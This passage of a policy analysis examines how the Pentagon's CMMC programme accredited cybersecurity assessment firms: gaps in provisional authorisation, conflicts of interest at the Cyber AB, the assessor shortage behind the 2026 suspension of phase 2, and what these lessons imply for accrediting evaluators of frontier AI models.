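The failures also involved conditions that firms were supposed to meet at the start, so the extra time for accreditation did not directly cause them, though it may have encouraged them. The Pentagon had no process for checking that the Cyber AB authorised only qualified firms, and planned to rely on the Cyber AB's future compliance with the international standard. The inspector general objected that the Cyber AB was already authorising firms. The promise of later accreditation had become a reason not to carry out checks in the meantime, which is a serious risk for any staged scheme.

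Nobody appears to have measured the quality of the assessments. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) criticised the Pentagon for not defining how it would analyse the results of its CMMC pilot or developing measures of whether the programme worked. The Pentagon could find out whether provisional recognition lowered quality by having its own existing team reassess a random sample of certified contractors, much as technicians repeated auditors' readings in Gujarat.

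### Whether anyone lost provisional status

The inspector general recommended suspending any firm that could not produce the missing agreements or show that its quality control lead was certified. The Pentagon instead had the Cyber AB collect the agreements. It also replaced the rule on quality control leads with one requiring a certified assessor to review each assessment. None of the 11 firms appears to have lost its authorisation over the gaps.

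The closest thing to a general test came when the final rule took effect. In November 2024, the head of the programme office told the inspector general's staff that every firm would have to be authorised again before doing assessments under the new rule. The Cyber AB then emptied its public list until 2 January 2025 and said it would list only individual assessors who met the new certification requirements. Provisional assessors who had not qualified by then would have dropped off. This was a tidy way to end provisional status, because it lapsed unless the holder acted, and no official had to single anyone out.

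The Pentagon treated the Cyber AB more leniently. Its contract originally required it to meet the international standard by 30 April 2023. It missed that date, and in November 2023 the Pentagon changed the contract to allow 24 months from the start of the revised programme. Officials explained that the old deadline belonged to the first version of CMMC. That explanation is fair, but the change gave the body that judges others' qualifications more than three and a half extra years to complete its own. Because there was only one accreditation body, the Pentagon could not easily have enforced the first deadline without stopping the programme.

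The firms' own deadline has not yet tested anyone, since the earliest 27-month period ends in April 2027.

### Conflicts of interest at the Cyber AB

In 2020, soon after it was founded, the Cyber AB advertised sponsorship packages of up to $500,000 to companies in the industry it was going to oversee. It withdrew the packages after critics called them "pay to play", and its chair left the board.

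A less obvious conflict of interest remains. Firms pay the Cyber AB to apply and again if it activates their authorisation, and its wholly owned subsidiary trains, examines and certifies individual assessors. The Cyber AB would therefore lose money, at least in the short term, by being strict.

The federal rule deals with this mainly by requiring the Cyber AB to have policies on conflicts of interest, ethics and professional conduct, which the assessment firms must also follow. The international standard for accreditation bodies covers impartiality and involves a review by the Cyber AB's peers, but the Pentagon postponed the deadline for meeting it. The Pentagon provides better protection by carrying out two of the 12 entry checks itself, including the security examination, so an applicant that fails that examination can't get in by paying the Cyber AB a fee.

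The Cyber AB also makes the final decision on disputed assessments. A contractor that thinks an assessor wrongly failed it can appeal to the assessment firm and then to the Cyber AB, but the law firm Holland & Knight (2024) points out that the rule provides no appeal to the Pentagon. Appeals also don't correct lenient assessments, because a contractor that passes has no reason to appeal.

### Too few assessors for the deadline

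The final rule brought CMMC into defence contracts in four phases over three years. McDermott Will & Emery's *DoD Issues Final Rule Establishing CMMC Program* notes that the Pentagon originally planned six months between the first two phases, then doubled the gap to a year.

| Phase | Starting date | What contracts would require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 November 2025 | Mostly self-assessment |
| 2 | 10 November 2026, now suspended | An outside assessment for many contractors with controlled information |
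| 3 | November 2027, now suspended | Government assessments for the highest level |
| 4 | November 2028, now suspended | CMMC in all the contracts it covers |

The longer gap was still not long enough. About 80,000 contractors need the certificate that outside firms issue, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout*. In late 2025 there were 92 firms and 633 certified assessors to serve them. Suppose that each assessment takes two certified assessors two weeks, and that an assessor works 46 weeks a year. The number of assessments they could complete each year would be:

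(633 × 46) / (2 × 2) ≈ 7,280

At that rate the first round would take 11 years, but each certificate lasts only three. To keep up, the Pentagon would need about 2,300 assessors. The assumptions are guesses, but they would have to be badly wrong for 633 assessors to be enough. In May 2026, experts quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) blamed the shortage for long waits and high fees.

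GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) had warned of this in March, finding that the Pentagon had no plan in case the private sector could not supply enough certified assessors. The Pentagon agreed to make one. It could have waived the requirement for contractors waiting for an assessment, but GAO thought relying on waivers would undermine the programme's main purpose.

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended phase 2 and all later phases. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said there were not enough assessors for the November deadline, according to the Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026), but officials put more weight on the cost to small businesses. (The administration now calls the defence department the Department of War.) Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026)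 explains that contracting officers had to remove requirements for outside assessments from both existing and new contracts. Contractors must still follow the security standard, but they again assess themselves, with occasional government checks.

The cost argument is weaker than it sounds. The Pentagon estimated that a first outside assessment would cost a small company about $102,000, with about $31,000 going to the assessment firm and the rest to preparation and staff time. The Small Business Administration's estimate of up to $594,000 also includes the cost of fixing the company's security. CSIS objects that critics confuse the cost of the assessment with the cost of security fixes that contractors with controlled information should have made years ago. Cancelling the assessment saves the cost of those fixes only for companies that were breaking the rules.

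Contractors' comments partly support CSIS. *CMMC Pause*, a post by Hive Systems, which sells CMMC services, describes reporting on internal Pentagon summaries of 997 responses. Some complained about assessors' fees, but respondents also frequently mentioned software licences, specialised systems, documentation and confusion about which information needed protection. Davies had said in September that more than half of the respondents supported the pause, according to *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026).

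By late October a Pentagon task force had discussed restarting phase 2 in a narrower form, but there was no new date. The firms that entered early have paid for insurance, training and their own security examination, and the law no longer creates customers for them. Some may decide that accreditation isn't worth the money. Legislators who want organisations to invest in becoming frontier evaluators should expect this to make those organisations wary, because a temporary suspension could bankrupt a small evaluator even if the legal requirement for evaluation later returned.

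The shortage would look different in frontier AI. Five to eight very large developers don't need thousands of evaluators, and a fee of $31,000, or even $3 million, would not drive any of them out of business. But the Pentagon's gradual phases ended in postponement, as did Europe's sudden requalification of medical device certifiers, so a gradual start doesn't guarantee enough assessors by a fixed date. The Pentagon could have started phase 2 only when the number of assessors reached a published target, or begun with the contractors holding the most sensitive information.

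### A fixed list of controls

The main reason to be cautious about applying CMMC to frontier AI is that CMMC assessors check whether a company has implemented a fixed list of 110 known requirements. They can learn to do this from a course and an assessment guide.

The inspector general's staff watched the Pentagon's team examine three applicants and agreed with 328 of its 330 conclusions. Both disagreements concerned the requirement to disable inactive accounts. One applicant had set no time limit for doing so, but the examiners passed it because it had only two employees. The other had no procedure for shared accounts, which the examiners thought were forbidden anyway. The Pentagon later conceded the first case and disputed the second.

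Agreement on more than 99 per cent of conclusions is impressive, even if the inspector general's staff were in the room rather than working independently. The AI judges in the 2025 joint testing exercise disagreed with human graders about a quarter of the time. But two of the three applicants should have failed on the inspector general's reading, because an applicant must meet every requirement. If a single word in a clear checklist can decide whether a firm gets a licence, a standard such as "adequate" will produce many more disputes.

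A fixed list also goes out of date. While the Pentagon was writing the CMMC rule, the standards agency published a new revision of the security requirements, but the Pentagon kept the old one. It was still using the old one in autumn 2026, while its task force considered when to switch. Davies also complained that CMMC protects data but does not cover the computers that run production lines, even though an attack on them could stop a factory from making weapons. This supports the critics' argument about freezing, and tests of frontier models change much faster than cybersecurity requirements.

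CMMC-style provisional recognition would therefore suit auditors who check whether an AI developer followed its framework and protected its files. It would suit model testing less well, because developers can replace their best models several times in 27 months. An evaluator could be authorised for its skill in testing one generation of models, then do all its provisional work on later ones that it had never shown it could test.
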